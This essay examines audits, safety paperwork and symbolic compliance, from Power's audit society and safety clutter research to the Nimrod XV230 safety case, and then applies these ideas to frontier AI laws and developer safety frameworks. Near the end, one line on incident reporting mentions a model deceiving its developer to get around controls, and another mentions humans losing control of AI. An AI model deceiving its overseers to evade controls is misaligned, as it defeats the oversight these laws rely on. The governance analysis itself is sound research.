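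Maltby also thinks that Power's history is too thin. Power treats the audit of company accounts as the model that the public sector later copied, but English government already had a well-developed system of audit in the twelfth century. After the Industrial Revolution, auditors elected by ratepayers, government-appointed district auditors and professional accountants competed for decades to audit the new town corporations. In 1974, about a third of those corporations still did not use professional accountants. Demand for audit could also fall, as it did in the cotton companies of Oldham. In the mid-nineteenth century, their small shareholders relied heavily on audited accounts, which the local newspapers printed. By the end of the century, large investors who preferred inside knowledge had bought them out.

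Her most important point is that some people want audits because they want the truth. Charities and trade unions have often demanded environmental and social audits that companies resisted. Even an audit a company pays for can turn up unwelcome facts, as when the accountants Ernst & Young reported lethal dangers to workers at a Nike factory in Vietnam in 1997. In her view, Power leaves out everyone who would gain from better auditing, including employees who might have left a failing company in time. The Nike case supports her argument, though the public learned of the findings because somebody leaked the report.

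She is less fair about some of Power's examples. To show that standards have real uses, she mentions the British standards that separate safe electrical goods from dangerous ones. Those standards involve testing the product itself, whereas the ones that best fit Power's argument, like BS 5750, deal with management systems.

Maltby finally turns to the people who admire the theory, many of them academics and doctors. In a 2003 article, Power described a typical victim of audit as an expert who keeps notes "just in case" and wonders why nobody trusts her any more. Maltby hears "a stifled chorus of fury at being made accountable" in this description. She may well be right that they are resentful, and patients and students do have an interest in checking on professionals. But resentful people can still be right that a form is useless, so their resentment does not show whether a given audit works.

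The first academic responses had been friendlier. Humphrey and Owen (2000), in *Debating the 'Power' of Audit*, questioned Power's explanation of audit's growth, his definition of audit, what he meant by auditability, and how he related audit to performance measurement. They also thought auditing could benefit society more than he generally allowed.

Their question about performance measurement matters for the research example. The national assessments graded universities, and the grades decided how much research money each received. If academics changed their work to win money, the funding formula caused the change, and they might have reacted the same way to a formula that involved no auditor. Power's theory requires the checking itself to have an effect, and his example does not separate that effect from the effect of the funding.

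### How Power replied, and what the evidence supports

Humphrey and Owen's article appeared in a 2000 issue of the *International Journal of Auditing* devoted to Power's audit society thesis. In the same issue, Bowerman, Raby and Humphrey (2000), in "In Search of the Audit Society", looked for the audit society in British health care, policing and schools. Power closed the issue with "The Audit Society: Second Thoughts", which took up their description of an "audit mess". The phrase suggests overlapping checks by bodies that pay little attention to one another, which is quite far from a society governed by a single logic.

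The claim that audit has exploded looks even weaker outside Britain. Maltby reports that Hood and colleagues (2004) compared public management in eight countries and found that audit had not grown dramatically and had even declined in importance. They called the claim a textbook case of "selection on the dependent variable", which means studying only places where the effect has occurred and concluding that it occurs everywhere. Later research sometimes repeated the fault. Cumming's doctoral thesis on the NHS in Scotland, *'The Audit Society' in action* (2014), started from the premise that performance assessment there was evidence of Power's audit society. A researcher who starts from that premise can learn a lot about how audit operates in hospitals, but can hardly find out that the theory is wrong.

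Power has accepted much of this. In his 2003 article he admitted that the evidence of harm was incomplete, and he argued that the idea was most interesting where systematic evidence was scarcest. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) names three weaknesses that critics had found: a focus on Britain, sampling on the dependent variable, and no theory of the mechanism behind audit's effects. His answer, the audit trail model, supplies a mechanism, but the other two weaknesses remain because the article is theoretical and uses a British university as its illustration.

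Digital technology may force larger changes. Power (2022), in *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?*, asks whether his arguments still hold now that firms collect data on people continuously and the boundaries between accounting, security and surveillance are blurring. The foreman at the chemical works might no longer need a form, because his phone records his route each morning. Faking the round would be harder, since he would have to send someone else out with the phone, but the auditor would still not know whether he was paying attention.

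Some organizations also resist better than the theory suggests. In a special issue of *Qualitative Research in Accounting & Management* for the book's anniversary, Roel Boomsma examined how far charities and other non-governmental organizations can push back when their funders demand more accountability.

There is good evidence that British oversight grew and that auditors of large organizations rely on control systems and samples. There is fairly good evidence that people change their behaviour to suit a measure when money or reputation depends on it. It is less clear whether checking alone has that effect, and no one has shown that audits of this kind do more harm than good overall. Power's claim that audits mostly produce comfort is an interpretation. Testing it would require comparing the results of similar organizations under heavy and light auditing, but the theory applies mainly to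 work whose results are hard to measure.

Power suggests that researchers could more easily measure the share of all working time that people spend recording and reporting on their performance. They could compare it between hospitals, countries or decades. It would include the pilot's checklist as well as the surgeons' afternoon, so they would also have to find out which records the staff use.

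## Safety paperwork that does not make work safer

An electrician may fill in several safety forms before starting work, and on most days no auditor will look at them. Power's theory partly explains this, since people keep records in case someone checks them later. Safety researchers have also asked whether filling in the forms makes anyone safer.

In 2018 Rae, Provan, Weber and Dekker defined safety clutter as the accumulation of procedures, documents, roles and activities that people perform in the name of safety but that do not contribute to the safety of operations. A form, a weekly meeting or an entire job can be clutter. The definition does not depend on motive, so a checklist that does nothing for safety is clutter even if the safety manager sincerely believes in it.

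In their view, clutter wastes time and also makes people cynical. People who spend time on pointless forms start to comply only on the surface, and they may then fill in the useful forms just as carelessly. Clutter can also block improvements, because anyone with a better way of doing a job has to get it past the procedures for the old one.

One way to judge a safety activity is by its contribution to the safety of the work, people's confidence in that contribution, and the consensus about it among the crew, the managers and the regulator. When electricians lock a switch in the off position before they work on a circuit, everyone on the site can explain how that prevents a death. A morning safety talk is harder to judge. It may help a little, but nobody can say how much, and the supervisor who gives it probably values it more than the crew do.

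### Duplication, generalization and over-specification

Suppose a forklift truck at the chemical works hits a visiting driver. The warehouse supervisor already inspects the yard every morning, but the insurer now wants an inspection on its own form, so she walks round once and writes the same answers twice, which is duplication. The company also orders everyone on site to wear a high-visibility vest, including accountants who never go near the yard, which is generalization. Finally, it expands the old advice to catch the truck driver's eye before crossing into a nine-page pedestrian procedure with an annual test, which Rae and his co-authors call over-specification.

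The notes to *What is safety clutter?*, a podcast episode about the paper, list symbolic application and attempted simplification among the forms of generalization. Managers may put accountants in vests to show that safety applies to everybody, or because they find one rule for the whole site easier to write and enforce than five.

Duplicating a safety check is clutter when the second check has no chance of finding what the first one missed. A supervisor who copies her answers on to the insurer's form, for example, will miss the same hazards twice. But engineers often duplicate a check on purpose. If a supervisor and a second inspector look independently and each misses one hazard in ten, together they miss only one in a hundred. Drew Rae therefore overstates the case in the episode by saying that when two activities perform the same function, "at least one out of the two is going to be unnecessary".

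### Easier to add than to remove

Companies don't regularly clear out safety clutter. *Safety clutter* (Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the 2018 paper's explanation as two asymmetries: adding a safety task is easier than removing one, and accidents and outside pressure keep prompting managers to add tasks, while they are rarely prompted to review old ones.

Adding a safety activity also requires less proof than removing one. A manager who proposes a new checklist after an accident can point to the accident, and nobody asks her to show that the checklist would have prevented it. According to *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, an account of the research on the website of the safety software firm myosh, none of the organizations studied demanded evidence before adding an activity. A manager who wants to drop the checklist has to show that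 nothing bad will follow, which she can hardly do. If someone is hurt a year later, her colleagues will remember that she proposed dropping it. Meyer and Rowan's theory also suggests that a company that drops a safety rule looks less careful to outsiders, whether or not the rule did anything.

Clutter can build up even if every addition was sensible. Suppose a company adds ten requirements a year, all useful at the time, and each year a tenth of the useful ones lose their purpose because the equipment or the jobs change. If it never removes any, after ten years it has 100 requirements, of which about 35 do nothing. After twenty years it has 200, and more than half do nothing.

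Attempts to simplify safety can make things worse. According to myosh, they tend to produce more generalization rather than less activity. A company that replaces five sites' rules with a single set will be tempted to apply the strictest rule on each subject at every site.

### Safety work and the safety of work

Dekker had described the wider trend in a 2014 article on the bureaucratization of safety. He gave several causes, including new regulation, fear of liability, more contracting out, and technology that makes data easier to collect and store. He granted that the trend had brought benefits, including fewer injuries and more consistent standards. But he argued that rules and administration now take up much of workers' and managers' time, and that people come to focus on compliance instead of the hazards in front of them. Dekker mostly explains where the demand for paperwork comes from,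 while the clutter paper explains why the paperwork stays after the demand has gone.

Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish safety work, which is what an organization does to manage safety and to demonstrate it, from the safety of work, which is the prevention of harm in daily operations. People in the field often treat the two as the same. *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad, 2020) describes safety work as activity that a business doesn't strictly need to meet its goals, and that people often do only because they care about safety for its own sake. Clutter is safety work that doesn't contribute to the safety of work.

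Safety work can be social, demonstrated, administrative or physical. At the chemical works, a director who opens every meeting with a word about safety is doing social safety work, and the manager who files the evacuation plan with the regulator is doing demonstrated safety work. The pedestrian procedure is administrative safety work, and a steel barrier between the trucks and the footpath would be physical safety work. Only the barrier protects people regardless of what they think of it. The other activities can protect people only by changing what they do. Filing the plan gives the company legitimacy even if it doesn't change anyone's behaviour, so the company has a reason to keep doing it whether or not it prevents injuries.

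*Smoke Screen Safety*, a post on a blog critical of the safety profession, lists the same four kinds but argues that safety is "none of these things", because it consists of helping people tackle risk. The disagreement is partly about words, but a supervisor who notices that a crane driver is exhausted and sends him home has made the work safer, and his action doesn't fit easily into any of the four kinds.

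### What researchers heard and saw on building sites

Construction is a natural place to look for clutter, because its safety systems are elaborate and many of its workers still die. *Decluttering Safety* (2025), a study from RMIT University in Melbourne, reports that the industry employs 9 percent of Australian workers and accounted for 23 percent of work-related deaths in 2023. For the study, Lim, Lingard and colleagues interviewed 18 people for 60 to 90 minutes each. Nine worked for contractors, three for trade unions, two for clients and two for regulators, and the others came from an employers' association and a consultancy.

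The interviewees complained that some practices have no protective value and survive as box-ticking, while others had a purpose but have become excessive. A union representative described a 32-page statement of how to do one job safely, and said he struggled to remember what he had read after the first three to five pages. An employers' representative said that because nobody read such statements, companies had added a short card for workers to fill in before each task. The card covered the same hazards, but companies kept the long statement as well.

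The third group consists of practices that no longer match the work. One company fitted its vehicles with trackers that showed where every driver was, but still required drivers to fill in a form about each journey.

Lim and colleagues identify ten causes of safety clutter, with outside audit prominent among them. One contractor said that four or five external auditors reviewed his company's system in a year and each had a different view of what it should contain, so the company kept rewriting it. This is close to the "audit mess" that Power's critics described. One of the regulators also said of some safety activities that "the juice isn't worth the squeeze". However, large building contractors, who would gain from lighter obligations, helped to fund the study, and its eighteen interviews can show only what people believe about clutter.

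Raheemy and colleagues, including Helen Lingard from the RMIT team, later held three focus groups with 29 safety professionals and spent about 200 hours observing 11 construction sites, according to a summary by the Australian Institute of Health and Safety (AIHS), *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds*. One participant spent more than 90 minutes each morning on overlapping forms before work could start. A supervisor said that one crew had sat through the same hazard information in three meetings in one day, all for the same task.

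Raheemy and colleagues conclude that clutter is a feature of how people carry out an activity, not of the activity itself. A briefing before a job may be useful on one site and wasteful on the next, where it comes too early or the wrong people attend. They call this conditional clutter, and most of their 11 types belong to it. The remedy is to redesign the activity. They reserve "pure clutter" for practices that are worthless however well people perform them, such as treating a company's total injury rate as a guide to the risk of a death. Most recorded injuries are minor, so a company can halve its rate by preventing cut fingers while the risk of a crane collapse stays the same.

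This study gives better evidence than the interviews that clutter takes up time. But Raheemy and colleagues did not compare injuries on more and less cluttered sites, and they say nobody has yet shown that clutter directly causes serious injuries or deaths. They make the more modest claim that time spent on useless forms is not available for planning lifts or checking scaffolds.

### Audits that lead to more paperwork

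In *Audit Masquerade* (2024), Ben Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae examined the corrective actions that followed safety audits and found that most dealt with documents and management systems, and few with physical hazards that might kill someone. An auditor at the chemical works might find an undated inspection form and an unguarded machine. If the company responds by redesigning the form, it can close the audit without putting a guard on the machine. Lim and colleagues cite the study as an examination of how far audits give organizations a false sense of security.

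Its result could have a more innocent explanation, because a company that had already dealt with its physical hazards would also have audits that found mostly paperwork faults. Ruling this out would require inspecting the same workplaces without looking at the files, to see whether serious hazards remained that the audits had missed.

Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae had earlier argued more broadly, in *Writing Plans Instead of Eliminating Risks* (2022), that written safety documents can reduce safety. Once a plan for working at height exists, people may treat the hazard as controlled, even though the plan itself does not stop anyone from falling.

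### The Nimrod safety case

A public inquiry reconstructed in unusual detail how the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft was written. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 took on fuel in mid-air over southern Afghanistan. As Haddon-Cave (2013) recounts in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, the crew received two warnings within 90 seconds of finishing. The pilots turned towards Kandahar, but six minutes after the first warning the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked on to a pipe at about 400 degrees, in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

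*The Nimrod Review* (2009), which the defence secretary commissioned from Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, traced the danger to three design decisions. The original builder fitted a hot-air duct in about 1969. Its successor added another hot-air system about ten years later and made in-flight refuelling permanent in about 1989. No one at the time seems to have considered how the three might interact.

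A safety case was supposed to find that sort of thing. The Ministry of Defence made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. Work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the passages of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's builders, carried out the first two phases of the safety case. The ministry's Nimrod team carried out the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The air crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had no part in the safety case. According to Haddon-Cave (2017) in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, very few of them even knew it existed.

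BAE had to list the ways the aircraft might kill its crew, judge how serious and likely each was, and show what kept it under control. It left 40 percent of the hazards "Open", meaning that nobody had yet shown they were under control, and 30 percent "Unclassified", meaning that they had no risk rating. Many were both, including Hazard H73, a fire started by the hot duct.

At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE's staff gave the impression that they had finished the work, and Haddon-Cave found that they deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them, and the man it sent to the main meeting had not been properly briefed. The ministry's team then rated the remaining hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's former leader later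 said that they had graded the explosion as "improbable" and that a higher grade would have led to further action.

### Safe anyway

Haddon-Cave thought the safety case was undermined by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This belief could weaken every step of the work. If everyone assumes that an aircraft is safe, the safety case becomes a collection of proof, so engineers search old design files instead of asking what could go wrong. They may then see an open hazard as a gap in the file rather than a danger to the crew. They may rate a fire as "improbable" because there hasn't been one in 30 years. And managers can give the job to a fairly junior person, as the ministry did, and not read the result.

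Thirty years of flying was some evidence that the Nimrod was safe, but weaker evidence than it seems. If every flight carried a one in 10,000 chance of a fatal fire, a fleet would still have about a 14 percent chance of making 20,000 flights without one. The Nimrod that refuelled over Afghanistan was also older and busier than the one that entered service in 1969, and it carried different equipment.

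There were also warnings. Nimrods had a history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, and in November 2004, four months before the safety case was finished, a hot-air duct burst on another aircraft, XV227. Haddon-Cave wrote that the burst duct should have been a "wake up call".

Most of the people involved seem to have believed what they signed. But Haddon-Cave found deliberate concealment at the handover, so the safety case was partly ceremony and partly deception. The ceremony helped the deception succeed, because a ministry team that expected trouble would have asked how many hazards were still open. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, BAE admitted failings in how it had applied its own procedures, accepted full responsibility for them and apologized.

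The Nimrod safety case was not a fantasy document, because engineers knew how to keep fuel away from hot pipes. Haddon-Cave concluded that proper care would have exposed the fire risks and prevented the loss of the aircraft. Such conclusions are easier to reach after an accident, but his is well supported because hazard H73 was already on the safety case's list.

### Assurance that cannot reveal danger

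Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, call it probative blindness when a safety activity provides assurance that it does not justify. They found this problem both in past accidents and in everyday safety work.

A safety activity gives evidence of safety only to the extent that its result would differ if the danger were real. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that an aircraft has no fatal flaw. A thorough review passes 99 percent of sound aircraft and 20 percent of flawed ones, so a pass raises the chance that this aircraft is sound to about 98 percent. Now suppose the reviewers don't read the reports, and pass 99 percent of sound aircraft and 95 percent of flawed ones. A pass then raises the chance only to 90.4 percent. The people at the sign-off meeting may feel equally reassured in both cases.

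The Nimrod's hazard list included the hazard that probably killed the crew. The process failed at handover and sign-off, where nobody who might have objected had read enough to do so, and the approval would probably have been the same whatever the list contained. An outsider assessing a safety case would therefore do well to ask what happened to the hazards it left open.

The standard ways of writing a safety case can encourage authors to assume that the system is safe. Many use a diagram called goal-structured notation, which begins with a claim such as "the system is safe" and branches down to the evidence for it. Haddon-Cave warned in 2017 that this can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because authors start with the conclusion. He preferred the advice of John McDermid and Tim Kelly at the University of York, who wanted authors to argue that the risks are controlled and to point out where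 they are not.

These problems were already known when BAE started work. At Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 train collision at Ladbroke Grove in London, which published its findings in 2001, a railway inspector called the use of consultants to write safety cases "completely ineffective". Another witness complained that auditors chased paper trails without checking what was happening on the ground.

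Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry keep safety cases but make them shorter, write them in-house with the help of air crews and engineers, and call them "Risk Cases". In 2017 he still described them as "invaluable". *MASSC*, the military aviation regulator's manual on the subject, still uses the term "safety case" and says that the method is widely regarded as good practice.

In their 2020 manifesto, Rae and colleagues found little or no research on whether safety cases generally make systems safer, after more than twenty years of academic writing about how to construct them. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) take the risk of confirmation bias seriously, but reply that researchers don't know whether most other safety activities improve safety either, because the effect is so hard to measure. Rae and colleagues also warn against drawing too much from accidents. Investigators examined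 the Nimrod's safety case because the aircraft exploded, and other aircraft may have flown safely for decades with equally bad safety cases.

### The danger of clearing too much away

The same lack of evidence makes it risky to discard paperwork. Lim and colleagues point out that nobody has tested what happens when companies remove supposed clutter, and that a company may get rid of something that protects people. A journey form that looks pointless on almost every trip may be how a dispatcher learns that a driver is missing when the tracker has failed. A written rule can also give a junior worker grounds for refusing a dangerous job, even if she never reads it on ordinary days.

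Research on surgical checklists shows how hard it can be to judge whether paperwork improves safety. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a short safety checklist in eight hospitals in different countries, and deaths among surgical patients fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent. Ontario later required its hospitals to use such checklists, but Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant fall in deaths across 101 hospitals there. The first study may have overstated the benefit, or many teams in Ontario may have ticked the boxes without talking to each other. If the teams only ticked the boxes, the checklist would be conditional clutter, and an administrator who scrapped it would lose something that works when people use it properly.

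Most of the field evidence on clutter also comes from the people who do the paperwork, and they know some parts of it much better than other parts. A scaffolder can say reliably whether anyone reads a form, how long it takes and whether it describes the job as he does it. The engineers at Kinloss had this kind of knowledge about the Nimrod, and leaving them out was one of the mistakes Haddon-Cave criticized most.

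The scaffolder is much less able to judge whether the form prevents a rare disaster. If he says that he has filled it in for ten years and it has never made any difference, he is reasoning as the ministry's team did about the Nimrod. He also doesn't see some of the useful work. Raheemy and colleagues cite a survey in which construction workers gave a low rating to the analysis of accident statistics, but head office would use those statistics, perhaps to stop buying a dangerous kind of ladder. The 2018 paper asks for consensus as well as contribution, which gives some protection against relying on one group's view, though a crew and its managers can agree and both be wrong.

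Companies could test more often whether their safety paperwork makes work safer. A company with forty sites could drop a doubtful form at twenty of them for a year and count the hazards that inspectors find at each site. Mid-air fires are too rare to study this way, but an organisation can still test whether a check finds a fault planted on purpose, as airports do when they send dummy weapons through their scanners. The ministry could have tested the Nimrod list by adding an invented, obviously lethal hazard marked "Open" and seeing whether anyone raised it at the handover.

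## Laws that accept a company's own documents as compliance

The Ministry of Defence required a safety case for the Nimrod, but the people who approved it had not read it properly. When a law requires a safety document, someone still has to decide what counts as a good one. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and legal scholar at Berkeley, argued that the regulated organizations often decide this themselves, and that the courts then adopt their answer. She called this legal endogeneity, because the law's content comes from the organizations it is meant to govern.

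### How employers came to define discrimination

Edelman developed the theory from American civil rights law and set it out in full in *Working Law* (2016). The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. According to *Organizations and Law*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on her work, the Act did not clearly define discrimination, so employers had to work out for themselves what compliance meant.

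Employers mostly responded with measures they could show to outsiders, such as written policies, grievance procedures, diversity training and annual performance ratings. In his 2018 book review *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, the sociologist Frank Dobbin writes that personnel managers and consultants exaggerated the legal danger, which helped them sell these measures to executives.

Managers and lawyers then began to treat the measures as what the law required. Suppose a woman complains that her supervisor never promotes women. The personnel office confirms that he filled in the appraisal forms and sends him on a training course, without finding out whether he discriminated.

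If an employee sues, the company's lawyer will show the judge the company's forms and training record. Dobbin describes how judges at first mentioned such procedures occasionally, then treated them as relevant, and eventually accepted them as a defence. In two 1998 decisions, the Supreme Court let employers use a grievance procedure as part of their defence against some harassment claims, provided they showed that they had taken reasonable care and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedure. Dobbin complains that in practice a judge can now look for a procedure and "check the box". An employer without one then looks careless, so more employers adopt one.

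Companies also have an advantage in shaping precedent because they are in court repeatedly. They can settle the cases they might lose and fight the ones likely to produce a favorable ruling.

Meyer and Rowan described organizations that departed from a rule while everyone politely avoided checking. In Edelman's account, the rule itself changes, so an employer can discriminate and still comply fully with the law as judges now read it.

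### A thousand court opinions

Edelman and colleagues tested the theory in *When organizations rule* (2011), using a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They coded whether the judge mentioned the employer's structures, whether the judge treated them as relevant, and whether the judge deferred to them. A judge deferred by inferring from a structure's presence that the employer had not discriminated, without seriously asking whether the structure worked.

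Deference increased over the period. It was most likely when plaintiffs lacked clout and when the legal theory required judges to rule on features of the organization they could not observe. The second result resembles Meyer and Rowan's claim that people rely on form where they cannot easily judge substance.

A companion study, *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on such structures uncritically. This is weaker evidence that the structures decided the cases, because judges write opinions to justify their rulings, and a judge already persuaded by other evidence might mention the grievance procedure as one more reason.

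The main objection to the 2011 study is that court opinions do not independently show whether the employer discriminated. King and Lenox could check chemical companies' promises against their emissions, but Edelman and colleagues had no comparable check. If grievance procedures improved between 1965 and 1999, some of the growing deference may have been reasonable. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a discussion of Edelman's book, raises the question of when symbolic structures might be effective, and even Dobbin, who finds her evidence overwhelming, accepts that they sometimes promote opportunity. But better procedures would not easily explain why judges deferred more when the plaintiff had less clout.

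Kimberly Krawiec, who applies the theory to financial regulation, identifies three factors in Edelman's book that encourage symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and intermediaries who interpret the law for companies. The new laws on advanced AI seem to have all three. They leave developers to define the main terms, nobody can count catastrophes that did not happen, and law firms are already explaining the rules to clients.

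### California's SB 53

California's legislators made AI safety frameworks compulsory in SB 53. They explained in the law that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public.

The law has been in force since January 2026. According to the copy in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53* (2025), its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework covering ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks from using its models internally. It must review the framework every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. When it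 releases a model, it must also summarize its risk assessments, which it can do in the system card it would probably have published anyway.

The legislators did not say how dangerous a model may be, or which tests are good enough. Each company describes how it "approaches" those questions. No official has to approve the framework. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments, and only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. Penalties are at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

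A company can now be fined for breaking its own framework. Before 2026, a developer that ignored its published policy mainly risked criticism. But the rule also makes specific promises riskier to make than vague ones. If one company promises that 20 outside biologists will test each model before release, another promises to "consult appropriate experts", and both use 15 biologists, only the first has broken its framework.

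SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Without this exception, developers would have reason to publish as little as possible. But the exception limits the ban mostly to deceit and carelessness, and many ceremonial documents are written by people who believe them. A court could find it hard to judge whether such a belief was reasonable if the whole industry shares it.

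### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies much of the Californian text. The final wording, in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten topics. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, members of the public cannot sue under the act over a poor framework.

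New York also creates a developer-funded office within its Department of Financial Services to run the scheme. The office can write rules and ask for more reporting than the act requires. If it uses these powers, the law will depend less on what companies choose to write. But according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final text omits two other checks that were in earlier drafts, outside audits and whistleblower protections.

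Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to mandate independent audits of frontier models. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text of the bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, starts the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor a year later. Under that text, the auditor judges whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days and send it to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

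*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the three statutes as a common regulatory model. A shared text is cheaper to comply with, but any weakness in the Californian original is likely to spread with it.

### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet those duties. According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers revise their frameworks, a signatory must keep a safety and security framework, assess it at least every twelve months, and send each update to the European Commission's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog of how and why the framework changed.

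Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so much of the Code's content also comes from the companies. But the Commission can question that content. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines are for breaches of the AI Act, and a well-written framework does not protect a company if the Commission concludes that the developer has failed to manage the risk.

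### Anthropic's second framework

In the July 2026 text of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and says it will handle legal requirements in separate compliance frameworks. One reason it gives is that laws such as California's SB 53 define catastrophic risk by specific thresholds. SB 53's threshold is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, while Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence.

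Anthropic issued the separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect, and revised it in March, June and July 2026. According to the changelog, the March revision changed the risk tiers in all four categories. In June Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons, and in July it changed the research threshold again to match the main policy.

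These changes are important, but outsiders cannot check them against the earlier texts. Zhu found that Anthropic had removed the first three versions from the website that hosts the framework. SB 53 requires a company to publish the modified framework and a justification, but not to keep the old one online. Anthropic may have wanted readers to use the current version, and Zhu infers no motive. The changelog goes a step beyond what California requires, but readers have to trust it, and Zhu found in a wider comparison that developers' own accounts often fail to identify material changes.

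The split also makes commitments harder to track. When Anthropic rewrote its main policy in February 2026, its commitments on security audits moved to the compliance framework, and according to Zhu, the company never connected the two in its account of the revision.

Anthropic keeps its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy separate from its legal compliance framework. The company can aim higher in the voluntary policy this way, because lawyers would have reason to remove the more ambitious parts if every sentence could lead to a fine. But if only the compliance framework counts as the "frontier AI framework" under SB 53, Anthropic could break a promise in its better-known policy without breaking the duty to follow its framework. The act defines such a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so a court might decide that both documents count.

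### Duties that are harder to meet on paper

Incident reports cover events, which a company cannot control as easily as it can write a policy. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. All three states require developers to warn the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, though. Most kinds involve death, injury or the harm from an actual catastrophe. The main exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would not count by itself. Reports are also exempt from public records laws, and the states will publish only anonymized, aggregated information,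 starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Regulators may learn something useful from the reports, but outsiders could not use them to compare companies.

Whistleblowers can reveal a gap between a framework and the daily work because they see both. In California, a developer may not punish employees whose job is to deal with critical safety risks for telling the authorities about a serious danger or a breach of the act. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to her dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update their directors on it every quarter. Other employees can rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations but is less useful for reporting a danger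 that breaks no law.

The Illinois audit has several protections that would have helped the Nimrod's independent adviser. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor must also have experience of working with experts in the safety of frontier models. She can read the unredacted documents, though the developer may require her to read them on its premises and limit her notes.

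The auditor's task is to check compliance with the legal duties and assess the developer's internal controls. Power called this the control of control. If the framework says that staff will run a certain test before release, she can find out whether they ran it. She does not have to ask whether the test would detect a dangerous model, and if the framework sets a threshold too high, a company that follows it can still pass. An auditor with technical staff could raise such problems in her recommendations, but the law does not require her to.

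The Commission's power to evaluate models comes closest to inspecting the work itself. Its staff could run their own tests and compare the results with what the developer wrote. California and New York have given their officials no such power. The power may influence companies even if the Commission seldom uses it, as long as they expect it might. The possibility of action by the federal regulator seems to have helped the American nuclear industry's inspection institute in the same way.

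## What the theories predict about AI developers

The theories above come from studies of schools, oil companies, hospitals and building sites. Each describes what organizations tend to do under particular conditions, so it applies to AI developers only to the extent that they work under similar conditions.

### How far the conditions hold

An AI developer's protection against catastrophe is as hard to measure as the chemical works' protection against a gas leak, but the new state and European laws show that outsiders still want assurance.

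The governance researcher Jonas Schuett has argued, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), that the high cost of pausing development gives AI companies strong incentives to comply superficially. He wanted them to have internal auditors check whether they kept their own commitments.

Nobody has experienced the worst events in the frameworks, such as humans permanently losing control of an AI system. But criminals carry out cyberattacks every day and defenders learn from them, so developers know much more about some of the risks in their frameworks than about others.

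AI developers differ most from Meyer and Rowan's schools in how easily outsiders can inspect them. Hardly anyone visited the schools' classrooms, whereas anyone with a subscription can question a released AI model. OpenAI and Anthropic have also brought in outside organizations to assess the risks of models before release. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) point out in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* that a company that commissions such an assessment chooses what the evaluators study and on what terms. Outsiders also find it much harder to learn how a company uses its models internally, or what managers said when a test went badly. If the theories are right, the gap between document and practice should be wider in these less visible areas than in anything a customer can try.

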